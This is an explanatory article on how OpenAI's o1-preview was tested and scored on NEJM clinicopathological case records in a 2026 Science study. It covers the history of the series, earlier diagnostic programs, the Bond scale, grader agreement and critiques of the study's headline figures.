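# OpenAI's o1-preview on published clinicopathological cases: the diagnosis test in the 2026 Science study

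## What is a clinicopathological case, and why are diagnostic programs tested on it?

A clinicopathological case (CPC) is a real patient's case published as a diagnostic puzzle. An expert reasons from the findings to a diagnosis before the confirmed answer is revealed. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) prints the most famous series, known as the Case Records, which comes from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Doctors read the cases to learn how to reason through a hard diagnosis, and for decades researchers have also used them to test how well computer programs can do it.

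In April 2026, *Science* published *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), which tested o1-preview, a model OpenAI had released in September 2024, on 143 clinicopathological cases. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the exact one in 78.3% of cases. The more commonly quoted figure, 88.6%, also counts very close diagnoses and covers only 70 of the cases.

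### How a case is built

Each case starts as a live event at the hospital called a clinicopathological conference, or CPC, a term doctors also use for the printed case. Caruso's *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*, on Harvard Medical School's news site, describes the order of events. The patient's own doctors first present the case in detail. An expert who took no part in the patient's care then explains to a room of colleagues, step by step, what could be wrong and what most likely is. Only after that do the patient's doctors reveal the real diagnosis. According to Massachusetts General Hospital's *History of the MGH Case Records*, the expert has only the medical history and preliminary test results, and a member of the pathology service presents the confirmed diagnosis with the evidence for it.

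While working through the case, the expert produces a *differential diagnosis*, a list of diseases that could explain the patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood. For a patient with chest pain, it might include heart disease, a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) and a disorder of the esophagus. The expert reorders the list with each further finding.

The printed version keeps the order of the conference. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025), which turned the whole series into test questions for AI, describes a section headed "Presentation of Case", then the expert's "Differential Diagnosis", then the follow-up tests and the final diagnosis. A researcher can cut the text after the first section and give a machine roughly what the expert had. The match is imperfect because the expert sometimes already knew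 the diagnosis or used information missing from the presentation, and Buckley and colleagues had to leave out such cases when they compared an AI system with the experts.

*Shop talk heard ’round the World* (2025), a history of the series by the hospital's Russell Museum, describes a case that shows how difficult these diagnoses can be. A 76-year-old woman had abdominal pain, constipation, weight loss and disorientation. High levels of porphyrins in her urine suggested acute intermittent porphyria, a rare inherited disorder, and her doctors treated her for it for four days. But lead poisoning can cause the same findings. Her daughter had been giving her dietary supplements that probably included traditional Ayurvedic medicines, which often contain lead, and a blood test found lead at more than 20 times the normal level. Porphyria was a reasonable guess, but a differential diagnosis that listed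 it first and omitted lead poisoning would have missed the answer.

The "pathological" in the name refers to the evidence that settles the case. In the early years this was the autopsy, the only way to be certain at the time. Surgical biopsy later largely replaced it, followed by laboratory and genetic tests, imaging and microbial cultures. A settled answer is a large part of why these cases are used to test diagnostic programs, because other collections of difficult cases often lack one. In *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases*, Fritz, Kleinhans and colleagues (2022) took 124 cases from a German online forum for physicians and found that most discussants agreed on a diagnosis in only 46.

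### A century of Case Records

The idea goes back to a medical student. In 1898 Walter Cannon, then at Harvard Medical School, argued for replacing the standard four-hour lectures with something more hands-on; he had come across the case method through a college roommate who went to Harvard Law School. Richard Cabot, a physician at the hospital, took up the cause. In 1910 he and the pathologist James Homer Wright began holding conferences every Thursday at noon on patients who had died, with the autopsy as the answer. Cabot started mailing printed cases to about 800 subscribers in 1915, and in 1923 the series moved into the *Boston Medical and Surgical Journal*, which, as Medical Xpress (2012) reports, took its present name in 1928. (The hospital's own short history has the series starting in 1924. Buckley and colleagues, who collected all 7,102 cases up to February 2025, date the first to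 25 October 1923.)

Cabot wanted the experts' mistakes published. When a student once asked whether he had considered rheumatic pneumonia, he replied that he had never thought of it, and the autopsy proved the student right. In 1978, NEJM published a misdiagnosis by Arnold Relman, its longtime editor. Benjamin Castleman, who co-edited a selection of the cases in 1960, held that a logical and instructive analysis mattered more than the correct diagnosis. If the answer was almost unattainable and the expert had dealt with the practical problems, he thought "it doesn't matter if the answer is wrong." Most researchers who test programs on the cases, however, grade only the final answer, a practice Buckley and colleagues criticize.

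The cases are hard because they are chosen to be instructive. The editor of the series, always a pathologist at the hospital, now publishes about 40 a year. Many involve a rare disease that looks like a common one, and a few involve a disease that nobody had described before. Arjun Manrai, a senior author of the *Science* study, told Caruso that the cases are "filled with distractions and red herrings". They are also dense. Buckley and colleagues divided 377 recent cases into separate clinical events, such as a period at home before admission, and counted an average of 8.1 per case. But an editor has made the cases much tidier than an ordinary hospital chart, which limits what a good score can mean for patients.

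Some Case Records are not useful for testing diagnostic skill. In 2002 the editor Nancy Lee Harris added cases about treatment, in which the expert knows the diagnosis from the start. Of the 409 cases published between January 2015 and February 2025, 377 had a "Differential Diagnosis" section.

### INTERNIST-1 and the first scores

In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted published a paper in *Science* on computers and medical diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues credit them with the standard that researchers still use, testing how well a system reasons through complex clinical cases. NEJM's series became the usual source of those cases. The cases have confirmed answers, and every diagnostic CPC also includes an expert's attempt at the diagnosis, so researchers can compare the program's performance with a human's.

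Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) made that comparison in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. INTERNIST-1 was a University of Pittsburgh program that attempted diagnosis across all of internal medicine. It held profiles of more than 500 diseases, which took 15 person-years to build. Each profile listed findings, with one score for how strongly the finding suggests the disease (0 to 5) and another for how often patients with the disease have it (1 to 5). Each finding also had a third score, the same for every disease, for how important it is to explain that finding.

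The program converted these numbers into points. For example, jaundice only weakly suggests alcoholic hepatitis (strength 1), so its presence added 4 points to the disease's score. Roughly half of patients with the disease have jaundice (frequency 3), so its confirmed absence subtracted 7 points. A finding that occurs in only one disease added 80 points to that disease's score. Each finding that a disease could not explain subtracted up to 40 points. The program settled on the leading disease once it was at least 90 points ahead of every other disease that could explain the same findings. Until then, it asked the user for more information.

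The team reviewed the first 42 cases of 1969 and kept 19. The other 23 each had at least one major diagnosis missing from the program's catalog, so the program could not have named it. The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. The team entered only findings that were also available to the expert, and counted a diagnosis as correct if the program or the doctor stated it outright or ranked it first on a list of diagnoses left unresolved.

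| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's clinicians | Case experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated outright | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, first on an unresolved list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses offered | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58%), the hospital's clinicians 28 (65%) and the experts 35 (81%). The 1982 program came within three diagnoses of the clinicians at a leading hospital, but the choice of cases helped it a good deal. It would have missed at least one major diagnosis in each of the 23 discarded cases, and the doctors had no assurance that the answer was in a catalog of 500 diseases. Miller and colleagues judged the program too unreliable for clinical use and wrote that nobody should use CPCs to validate a program for that purpose.

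### Commercial programs and the problem of different cases

Other programs followed, including DXplain, Iliad, QMR and Isabel, several of them commercial. The user entered a patient's findings and received a list of possible diseases. The list could be very long, and in one study QMR produced an average of 48.5 diagnoses per case. Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, pooled 28 studies of such programs, on many kinds of cases. The right diagnosis was on the list 70% of the time (95% confidence interval, 63 to 77%).

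The individual results behind that average ranged from 25% to 98%, and the 98% came from five cases. The right diagnosis also counted as a success wherever it appeared on the list, a much easier standard than the one Miller and colleagues had applied to INTERNIST-1. Two of the studies reported that the right diagnosis came first 23% and 28% of the time. The programs did worse on complex cases than on easy ones, which is discouraging because doctors would mostly want help with the complex ones.

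Fritz and colleagues tested two programs on 50 cases from NEJM. They describe these as special case reports, each with an expert diagnosis and five alternatives, so they may not all be CPCs in the sense used here. One team member reduced each case to search terms, about seven on average. Isabel, a commercial program, listed the expert's diagnosis among its first ten suggestions in 34 of the 50 cases (68%). Memem7, a non-commercial program that two team members had built, listed it in 28 (56%), with no limit on the length of its list. The difference between the two programs could easily be due to chance. Two physicians on the team without special expertise in the cases, one of whom had helped build Memem7, also attempted them and identified 14 (28%). Their score is a low standard for comparison and gives little indication of how a specialist or a well-prepared internist would have done.

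Fritz and colleagues also ran the same two programs on two other collections of cases. On 74 telemedicine cases from Afghanistan, Isabel found the expert diagnosis in 30% and Memem7 in 54%. On the 46 usable cases from the German forum, Isabel did better, with 74% to Memem7's 33%. Because the programs hadn't changed, these results show that scores on different sets of cases can't be compared directly, even when the gap is very large.

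The *Science* paper includes a chart of how diagnostic programs and language models performed on NEJM CPCs from 2012 to 2024. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) note in the study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, that the systems in the chart were tested on different sets of CPCs. Some of the gap between an old program and a new model may therefore come from differences in case difficulty, and readers can't tell from the chart how much.

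### What kind of program o1-preview was

INTERNIST-1 needed every case translated into its own vocabulary of about 3,550 findings, and it could not represent the order in which the findings appeared. Isabel took up to ten symptoms. A *large language model*, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, can work directly from the printed case. Its training lets it answer questions in ordinary prose and give a differential diagnosis when asked. Nobody writes disease profiles for it, so researchers have no catalog to check when deciding which cases are fair.

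A *reasoning model* is a large language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released its first public model of this kind, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Newer models, such as OpenAI's o3, had replaced it by the time the *Science* paper appeared.

When a model is tested on published cases, the answers may have been in its training text. Miller's team faced a smaller version of this problem with INTERNIST-1. They had used many NEJM cases while developing the program, so they tested it on NEJM cases from 1969, which they had never run through it. For o1-preview, outsiders have only the *pretraining cutoff* to go by, the date after which no text entered the model's main training data. That date was October 2023, and most of the 143 cases were published before then.

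The *Science* study used those 143 cases in the first of its six experiments. Later experiments used other written cases, and the last involved patients in a Boston emergency department.

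## How was the test run, and how was each answer graded?

The 143 cases are all the diagnostic Case Records that NEJM published from 2021 to September 2024. According to the preprint by Brodeur and colleagues, a case counted as diagnostic if its printed version had a section headed "Differential Diagnosis". Under this rule, the researchers left out cases about treatment but could not drop a case for being too hard or too rare. Miller's team, by contrast, had left out cases that INTERNIST-1 could not have fully solved.

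Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023) had already tested GPT-4 on 70 of the cases, all from 2021 and 2022, in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before it had any reasoning models. Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman also co-wrote the *Science* study, which takes much of its procedure from the earlier one. The GPT-4 study started with 80 cases but dropped four that Kanjee and Rodman judged not to be diagnostic puzzles and six that were too long for a single chat. The rule for o1-preview does not exclude long cases, so those six are presumably among the other 73.

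### What the model read

In the GPT-4 study, the researchers pasted each case into the chat, up to the point where the expert begins to respond. Brodeur and colleagues likewise gave o1-preview the opening section, "Presentation of Case".

The test used only text, so if a case depended on a CT scan or a photograph of a rash, the model had to rely on whatever the doctors had written about it. Kanjee and colleagues note that their protocol left important diagnostic information out of some cases, which probably lowered GPT-4's results. But a written description of a scan could also help the model, because a radiologist has already done part of the interpretation.

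### The prompt, the model and the number of answers

For their GPT-4 study, Kanjee and colleagues developed a prompt by trial and error on the first seven cases of 2023. The prompt explained how clinicopathological conferences work and asked for a differential diagnosis ranked by probability. It put no limit on the length of the list, according to *Can ChatGPT Solve the Tough Cases?* (Walsh-Blackmore, 2023), a summary of the study for doctors. Brodeur and colleagues adapted this prompt for o1-preview and kept the unlimited list. Their version explicitly states that there is no limit, according to *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique of the *Science* study by allenlimd. The lack of a limit matters because a longer list is more likely to include the right disease.

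The seven practice cases fall within the date range of the o1-preview test cases. If all seven have a "Differential Diagnosis" section, about 5% of the test cases helped shape the prompt. Ideally the two sets would not overlap, but the effect is probably small because the researchers were adjusting the wording to suit GPT-4, not o1-preview, and none of the seven is among the 70 cases behind the 88.6% figure.

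Brodeur and colleagues used the model "o1-preview-2024-09-12" through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to a model and receive the reply. The date in the name identifies a fixed version, whereas OpenAI can change the model in the ChatGPT app from one week to the next. According to the allenlimd critique, the runs took place between September 2024 and August 2025, with "reasoning effort" set to high and up to 65,536 tokens (word fragments) of output. These settings describe the whole study, which also tested a later model, o1, on emergency patients, so they may not all apply to the NEJM cases.

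After the model produced its list, the researchers asked it in the same conversation which tests it would order next, and graded that answer separately.

Brodeur and colleagues do not say how many times they ran each NEJM case. For other experiments, they report three answers per case for questions about treatment, one for a set of older diagnostic cases and 100 for questions about probability. They give the graders' agreement on the NEJM cases as a count out of 143, which implies one graded list per case. A language model's output is partly random, so a second run could have produced a different list. Lucky and unlucky runs should largely cancel out over 143 cases, but one list is weak evidence of how reliably the model can solve any single case, including the striking examples the researchers chose to print.

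### The Bond scale

The graders gave each list a *Bond score*, which measures how close a differential diagnosis comes to the true diagnosis. The scale comes from *Differential Diagnosis Generators*, a 2012 comparison of diagnostic programs by Bond, Schwartz and colleagues. They found 23 programs and kept the four that met their criteria, which included producing a list of diagnoses and not just references to articles. Medical students entered the findings from 20 cases. The cases came from the 2010 Case Records and a self-assessment course for internists, according to the blog Real Psychiatry. Isabel and DXplain each averaged 3.45, Diagnosis Pro 2.65 and PEPID 1.70.

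Kanjee and colleagues reproduce the wording of each level and illustrate it with one of GPT-4's lists.

| Score | Wording | Confirmed diagnosis | What GPT-4 listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | "the actual diagnosis was suggested in the differential" | Encephalitis due to Behçet disease | Neuro-Behçet disease, in first place |
| 4 | "the suggestions included something very close, but not exact" | Heart muscle inflammation from *Listeria* bacteria | Lyme carditis first, then other heart infections and inflammations |
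| 3 | "the suggestions included something closely related that might have been helpful" | Infection with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium | Skin infections with other bacteria |
| 2 | "the suggestions included something related, but unlikely to be helpful" | Brain inflammation related to cerebral amyloid angiopathy | Autoimmune encephalitis first, then other brain diseases |
| 0 | "no suggestions close to the target diagnosis" | Anti-MDA-5 dermatomyositis, an autoimmune disease | Valley fever first, then lupus and others |

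The scale has no grade of 1. The abstract of the 2012 paper describes scores of "one through five", but the scale went down to zero. The 95% confidence interval for PEPID's average of 1.70 runs from 0.71 to 2.69, which is wider than 20 scores between 1 and 5 could produce with that average, so some of the scores must have been zeros. The missing grade would affect an average, because "related" and "not close" are two points apart. It doesn't affect the *Science* study's main results, which are percentages of cases.

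The 78.3% figure is the *exact rate*, the share of cases that scored 5 on this scale. The 88.6% figure, for 70 cases, is the *exact-or-very-close rate*, which also counts scores of 4.

A disease's position on the list has no effect on the score. In the *Erysipelothrix* case, o1-preview put anthrax first, tularemia second and the correct infection third, and received a 5. The researchers recorded separately how often the first diagnosis was correct. That measure was the primary outcome chosen in advance for the GPT-4 study, and the Bond score was a secondary outcome. For o1-preview, Brodeur and colleagues made the quality of the whole list a primary outcome.

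Awarding a 5 mostly requires checking whether the right disease is on the list. The line between 4 and 3 is much less clear, as two of the GPT-4 examples show. In the *Listeria* case, the model named infections of the right organ but not the right bacterium, and received a 4. It did the same in the *Erysipelothrix* case, where the organ was the skin, but received a 3. A doctor could defend both grades, perhaps because the treatments differ, but only the first list would count as a success in the exact-or-very-close rate. Kanjee and colleagues acknowledge "some subjectivity" in the measure.

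### The two graders

Kanjee and Rodman graded o1-preview's lists themselves. Both are attending physicians in internal medicine, meaning fully trained doctors who supervise others. Each scored all the lists independently, and they then resolved their disagreements by discussion. In three of the other experiments, a third physician resolved disagreements between graders.

The two graders gave the same score in 120 of the 143 cases (84%), as Brodeur and colleagues report. That sounds high, but some of the agreement would have happened anyway. If two graders each gave a 5 to 78% of the lists completely at random, they would still both give a 5 to the same list 61% of the time (0.78 × 0.78). *Kappa* (κ) is a measure of how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. In its simplest form it is

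κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the share of cases on which the graders agreed and C is the share expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each score. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Here A is 0.84. If both graders used the scores about as often as they appear in the final results, C would be roughly 0.63, because the rarer scores add a little to the 0.61. That gives a κ of a little under 0.6.

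The published value is higher, 0.66, and the likely reason is that Brodeur and colleagues used a version called linear-weighted κ. The simple version treats a 5 against a 4 as just as bad as a 5 against a 0. The weighted version takes the size of the gap into account:

κ = 1 − (average gap between the two scores) / (average gap expected by chance)

A κ of 0.66 means the graders' scores differed, on average, by about a third as much as would be expected by chance. Brodeur and colleagues call this "substantial" agreement, the usual label for values from 0.61 to 0.80.

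In the GPT-4 study, Kanjee and Byron Crowe scored the lists, and Rodman decided the disputed cases. Kanjee and Crowe agreed on only 46 of 70 lists (66%, κ = 0.57). Agreement may have been higher for o1-preview because more of its lists contained the exact diagnosis, which makes them the easiest to agree on, rather than because the grading was more careful.

In the remaining 23 of the 143 cases (16%), two of the study's authors settled the final score by discussion. Brodeur and colleagues do not report how many of these disagreements were about whether a list deserved a 5, so it is hard to say how much they affected the rate of exact diagnoses.

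### Did the graders know that the answers came from a model?

The graders of the NEJM cases almost certainly knew that the answers came from o1-preview. All the lists in that experiment did, and Rodman had helped to conceive the study. Brodeur and colleagues describe blinding, which means hiding the source of an answer from the person grading it, only for the experiment with emergency patients. In that experiment, two other physicians graded a mixture of lists from doctors and models. When asked to guess the source of each list, one answered "Can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%. Aldo Faisal, a professor of AI and neuroscience at Imperial College London, praised the study's "blinded comparisons on real ER cases" in comments to the Science Media Centre, but that praise does not apply to the NEJM cases.

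Knowing the source of a borderline list could lead an enthusiast to grade it leniently and a skeptic to grade it harshly. Neither grader declared a financial tie to OpenAI. Rodman is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, a competitor, and Kanjee receives royalties from two medical publishers. But people who have spent months on a study usually have some expectation of how it will turn out. If a shared expectation made both graders lenient in the same way, they would still agree closely, so κ would not reveal the bias.

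This problem is unlikely to affect the exact rate much, because the grader mainly has to compare the names on the list with the name of the confirmed disease, though a broader or narrower term still requires some judgment. The exact-or-very-close rate is more vulnerable because it depends on the unclear line between scores of 4 and 3. Brodeur and colleagues use this rate to compare o1-preview with GPT-4. They took GPT-4's scores from the 2023 study, which makes it a *historical control*, a comparison group whose results come from an earlier study. The 2023 graders also knew which model they were grading, but they had no successor to compare it with. In the later study, Kanjee and Rodman knew that they were scoring a newer model against an older one whose results they had published themselves.

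A blinded regrade could have removed most of this doubt. Physicians who had not worked on either study would have graded both models' lists for the 70 cases, with all 140 lists shuffled and in the same format.

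## What did o1-preview score, and what did the scoring reward?

The correct diagnosis came first on o1-preview's list in about half of the 143 cases and appeared somewhere on the list in more than three-quarters. Brodeur and colleagues report four success rates, each based on a different definition of success.

| What counted as a success | Cases | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis first on the list | about 75 of 143 | 52% | 44–61% |
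| Exact diagnosis anywhere on the list (Bond score 5) | 112 of 143 | 78.3% | 70.7–84.8% |
| At least a potentially helpful diagnosis (Bond score 3, 4 or 5) | 140 of 143 | 97.9% | 94.0–99.6% |
| Exact or very close diagnosis (Bond score 4 or 5) | 62 of 70 | 88.6% | about 79–95% |

The case counts are calculated from the percentages. The paper's text gives no interval for the last row, so the table uses a standard binomial interval for 62 successes in 70. All four intervals reflect only the chance variation in which cases were in the test. They don't account for lenient grading or the chance that a second run would have produced a different list.

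Of o1-preview's lists, 112 scored 5, 28 scored 3 or 4, and three scored 0 or 2, so it rarely missed completely. But in about 37 cases, a third of those in which it listed the exact diagnosis, it ranked another disease higher.

The 52% is less certain than the 78.3%, because another result in the same study is hard to reconcile with it. To compare o1-preview with doctors, Brodeur and colleagues calculated how often the correct diagnosis was first on the list (*top-1 accuracy*) or among the first ten (*top-10 accuracy*) in 101 cases. allenlimd quotes the results from the supplement as 66.3% and 81.2%. The first figure means that 67 cases had the correct diagnosis in first place. If all 101 cases are among the 143, only about eight of the other 42 (19%) can have had the correct diagnosis first, although about 30 of those 42 had it somewhere on the list. The difference between 66% and 19% is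 too large to be due to chance. The 101-case comparison may have used a looser standard for a correct first diagnosis, but the paper's main text does not explain the discrepancy.

### Why news reports quote different figures

The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview outperforms doctors in diagnosing tricky medical cases, study finds*, which covered the preprint, reports that the model "correctly diagnosed" 78.3% of all cases and did even better on 70 of them, "accurately diagnosing" 88.6%. The two figures use different definitions of success, so comparing them doesn't show whether o1-preview did better on those 70 cases. The first is the exact rate, and the second is the exact-or-very-close rate, which also counts lists that never name the patient's disease.

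So 88.6% is not the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis. GPT-4's list in the *Listeria* case, for example, counts as a success even though it lacked the right bacterium.

The 78.3% exact rate covers all 143 cases, while the 88.6% exact-or-very-close rate covers only 70, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of lists that were very close without being exact. The paper's text doesn't give the exact rate for the 70 cases or the exact-or-very-close rate for all 143. The exact-or-very-close rate for all 143 must be between 78.3% and about 94%, since at least eight of the lists (the eight failures among the 70) scored 3 or lower.

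Like reporters, Brodeur and colleagues have used these terms loosely. In the preprint, they wrote that o1-preview can produce "a high quality differential in almost 90 percent of cases", without adding that the only figure near 90% came from about half the cases. In the *Science* paper, they call the model "accurate" in 97.9% of cases, a figure that includes lists that scored 3. By that standard, GPT-4 was accurate in the *Erysipelothrix* case, although the several bacteria it named were all wrong.

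In the same study, o1-preview's median score was 89% on five written cases about how to manage a patient, while doctors without AI help scored 34%. allenlimd calls this comparison the study's most quoted result. The 89% is a separate result from the 88.6%, though it looks like that figure rounded up.

The 67% figure comes from the emergency department experiment, which involved different patients and a later model, o1. Much of the coverage in April 2026 concentrated on that experiment, including Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study*. Here too, a list counted if any of its entries, up to five, was exact or very close. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, described the 67% as something stricter, the share of cases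 with "the correct diagnosis". allenlimd went further and wrote that o1 had put the correct diagnosis at the top of its list that often.

### What earns points and what doesn't

Graders using the Bond scale score a list of diagnoses only by its best entry, so the other entries can't raise or lower the score.

This makes sense if the list is meant as a reminder. Doctors who ask for a second opinion on a difficult case mostly want to know what they haven't thought of. They can still test for the right disease if it is third on the list, but they may never consider it if it is missing. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science at the University of Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that systems like this are starting to look useful for considering a wider range of diagnoses. Harrison, who edits the journal *NEJM AI* with the study's senior authors, added that a good list is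 not the same as better care.

The scale works less well for judging answers that someone intends to act on. It ignores rank, so a model that puts the likeliest diseases first scores no higher than one that lists the same diseases in random order. It also doesn't penalize wrong entries, however far-fetched or dangerous, though a doctor who takes one seriously may order a scan, a biopsy or a drug to deal with it. Peter Brodeur, the study's co-first author, says in Ticong's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model can get the top diagnosis right and still suggest needless tests that expose the patient to harm.

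A grader who looks only for the confirmed disease will also miss dangerous omissions. Even if a patient's chest pain turns out to come from the esophagus, a list of possible diagnoses that leaves out a heart attack is a bad one. Brodeur and colleagues checked for such omissions separately, using virtual patients from a teaching program called NEJM Healer. They measured the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses that appeared on each list at the first stage of the case. o1-preview's median was 92%, not significantly better than the results for GPT-4, attending physicians or residents (doctors still in training).

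Confidence doesn't affect the score either, so a model that names the right disease receives the same 5 whether it calls that disease nearly certain or barely possible. Aldo Faisal told the Science Media Centre that language models still make things up confidently, that fluent writing makes a wrong answer more dangerous, and that the paper doesn't address this risk. In another of the study's experiments, o1-preview was too confident about a written case of possible pneumonia. The preprint reports that it put the probability before any test at 70%, the median of 100 answers, when the reference range was 25 to 42%. The clinicians who had answered the same question did worse, with a median of 80%.

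Finally, the scoring gives a correct guess as much credit as a careful deduction. Brodeur and colleagues graded written reasoning separately, again on the NEJM Healer cases, using a ten-point scale called R-IDEA. o1-preview received a perfect score on 78 of 80 responses. This is good evidence that it can set out its reasoning in the form doctors expect, but because the cases were different, it doesn't show how the model reached its answers on the 143 diagnostic cases.

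Stricter scoring can make language models look far worse. Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning* describes a study in which models usually named the right final diagnosis, but every model failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. According to Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models*, a response counted as a failure unless it was fully correct, with no partial credit. Under that rule, a list can presumably include the patient's actual disease and still fail because it omits another disease the graders wanted. The same list would score 5 on the Bond scale. That study and the o1-preview study used different cases and gave the models different amounts of information, so neither refutes the other. But similar lists could produce both a headline that AI fails at differential diagnosis and one that it beats doctors.

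### Three examples

The preprint gives both models' full lists of diagnoses for three cases.

| Case | Confirmed diagnosis | GPT-4's first choice | GPT-4's list | o1-preview's first choice | o1-preview's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36-2021 | *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae* infection | *Streptococcus* skin infection | 9 entries, score 3 | Anthrax of the skin | 7 entries, score 5 |
| 37-2021 | Anti-MDA-5 dermatomyositis | Valley fever | 10 entries, score 0 | Anti-MDA-5 dermatomyositis | 8 entries, score 5 |
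| 26-2022 | Langerhans-cell histiocytosis of the lung and liver | Eosinophilic granulomatosis with polyangiitis | 9 entries, score 0 | Langerhans-cell histiocytosis of the lung, with spread beyond it | 7 entries, score 5 |

**Case 36-2021.** The patient had a skin infection with *Erysipelothrix*, a bacterium that people catch from animals and fish. o1-preview listed cutaneous anthrax as the "Most Likely Diagnosis". Its response scored 5 because the correct infection was third on its ranked list. The four entries below it were a deep streptococcal infection, a staphylococcal infection, cat-scratch disease and tick-borne relapsing fever.

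GPT-4 listed skin infections caused by six other kinds of bacteria, including two infections caught through contact with animals. It also listed compartment syndrome (a dangerous build-up of pressure in a limb), Lyme disease and erysipelas. Erysipelas is a streptococcal infection with a name similar to the correct diagnosis, but it is a different disease.

The difference in scores is fair in one respect. Unlike GPT-4's list, o1-preview's included the right bacterium, so a doctor reading it could have asked the laboratory to look for it. But the caption in the preprint describes all three cases as "correctly diagnosed" by o1-preview, which is misleading for this one. The model's first answer was anthrax, a diagnosis alarming enough to bring in the public health authorities. Both models would have failed if only the first answer had counted.

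In Case 37-2021, the correct diagnosis was anti-MDA-5 dermatomyositis, a rare autoimmune disease named after the antibody that identifies it. o1-preview ranked it first and named the antibody. Five of the seven wrong diagnoses on o1-preview's list were also on GPT-4's, including valley fever, which GPT-4 ranked first and o1-preview ranked third.

The correct diagnosis in Case 26-2022 was Langerhans-cell histiocytosis, a disease in which one type of immune cell builds up and damages organs. GPT-4 seems to have focused on a single clue, since seven of the nine diagnoses it listed had names referring to eosinophils, a kind of white blood cell. None of the nine was correct, and the list scored 0.

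o1-preview put the right disease first. Its other six entries were metastatic cancer, a parasitic infection, hypereosinophilic syndrome, Churg-Strauss syndrome, sarcoidosis and a fungal infection. Every one of those is on GPT-4's list in some form (Churg-Strauss is an older name for GPT-4's first choice). So the whole difference between a 0 and a 5 came from one entry. The graders also accepted "extrapulmonary involvement", meaning disease outside the lungs, for a confirmed diagnosis that specified the liver. That seems reasonable, but even a 5 can take some judgment.

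Brodeur and colleagues chose these cases because o1-preview had succeeded where GPT-4 had failed, so they are not typical. GPT-4 did better than o1-preview in five of the 70 shared cases, but none of those five is among the preprint's three examples.

### Does the scale reward long lists?

The effect of a list's length on the exact rate can be written as a sum. If p₁ is the share of cases in which the right disease is first on the list, p₂ the share in which it is second, and so on, then for lists of n entries

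exact rate = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

None of these shares can be negative, so adding an entry can raise the exact rate but never lower it. For o1-preview, p₁ is 0.52 and the later positions together add 0.26.

allenlimd made this the first objection in an eLetter, an online comment that *Science* published in May 2026. With rank ignored and no limit on length, the argument goes, the test favors a model that lists everything. As evidence, allenlimd cites the 15-point gap between top-1 and top-10 accuracy on the 101 cases, which the eLetter attributes to "enumeration value rather than diagnostic precision". The gap between the first-place rate and the exact rate on all 143 cases, 26 points, would have made the argument look stronger.

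The researchers raised much the same worry in the preprint, where the first limitation is that o1-preview "tends towards verbosity", which might have led to higher scores. The Decoder reported this warning, but the *Science* paper leaves it out of its limitations without explaining why. It should have stayed in, because the NEJM lists still had no limit on length. Brodeur and colleagues did cap the lists at five diagnoses in the emergency-room test.

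OpenAI's o1-preview put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of these very hard cases. Long lists cannot have affected that figure, because extra entries after the first don't change whether the first is right. Brodeur and colleagues also report that o1-preview beat a group of doctors on both top-1 and top-10 accuracy, so its lead did not depend on counting the lower entries.

The other 26 points came from correct diagnoses lower on the list, and these can't all be dismissed as padding. A differential diagnosis normally includes several diseases, and doctors' lists also show a gap between top-1 and top-10 accuracy. Listing diseases at random would rarely succeed. INTERNIST-1's catalog had about 500 diseases, and seven random picks from it would include any particular one 1.4% of the time. Placing *Erysipelothrix* third out of seven requires knowledge of the bacterium and of how it fits the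 patient. The exact rate measures how often o1-preview listed the right disease, but it is a much weaker measure of how well the model could choose among the diseases it listed.

In all three examples, o1-preview's list was two entries shorter than GPT-4's, and in two of them its first entry was correct. This suggests that o1-preview didn't do better simply by listing more diagnoses, since three shorter lists would be surprising if its lists were generally much longer than GPT-4's. But three hand-picked cases can't establish how long its lists usually were, and length matters least when the correct disease is listed first. An entry such as "Fungal Infections (e.g., Histoplasmosis, Blastomycosis)" also covers several diseases.

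Verbosity may also have meant long explanations rather than long lists. In the printed examples, many of o1-preview's entries end in a colon with nothing after it, as if someone had cut an explanation. Explanations don't add diseases to the list, but they might make a borderline entry more persuasive to a grader.

The exact-or-very-close rate is more susceptible to both effects than the other main rate. A patient usually has one right diagnosis, but a grader might accept several others as very close, so each extra entry has more chances to count.

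allenlimd offers a second line of evidence, from the study's other experiments. The eLetter argues that o1-preview's advantage was largest where the scoring rewarded long answers, as in the management cases, and small or absent where it required focused judgment. The management cases do fit, because the example rubric in the supplement mostly adds points for each item mentioned and takes none away for needless tests. But one of allenlimd's examples of focused judgment is the count of cannot-miss diagnoses, and a longer list can only improve that count. If o1-preview had been winning by enumeration, it should have had an advantage there, and it had no significant one.

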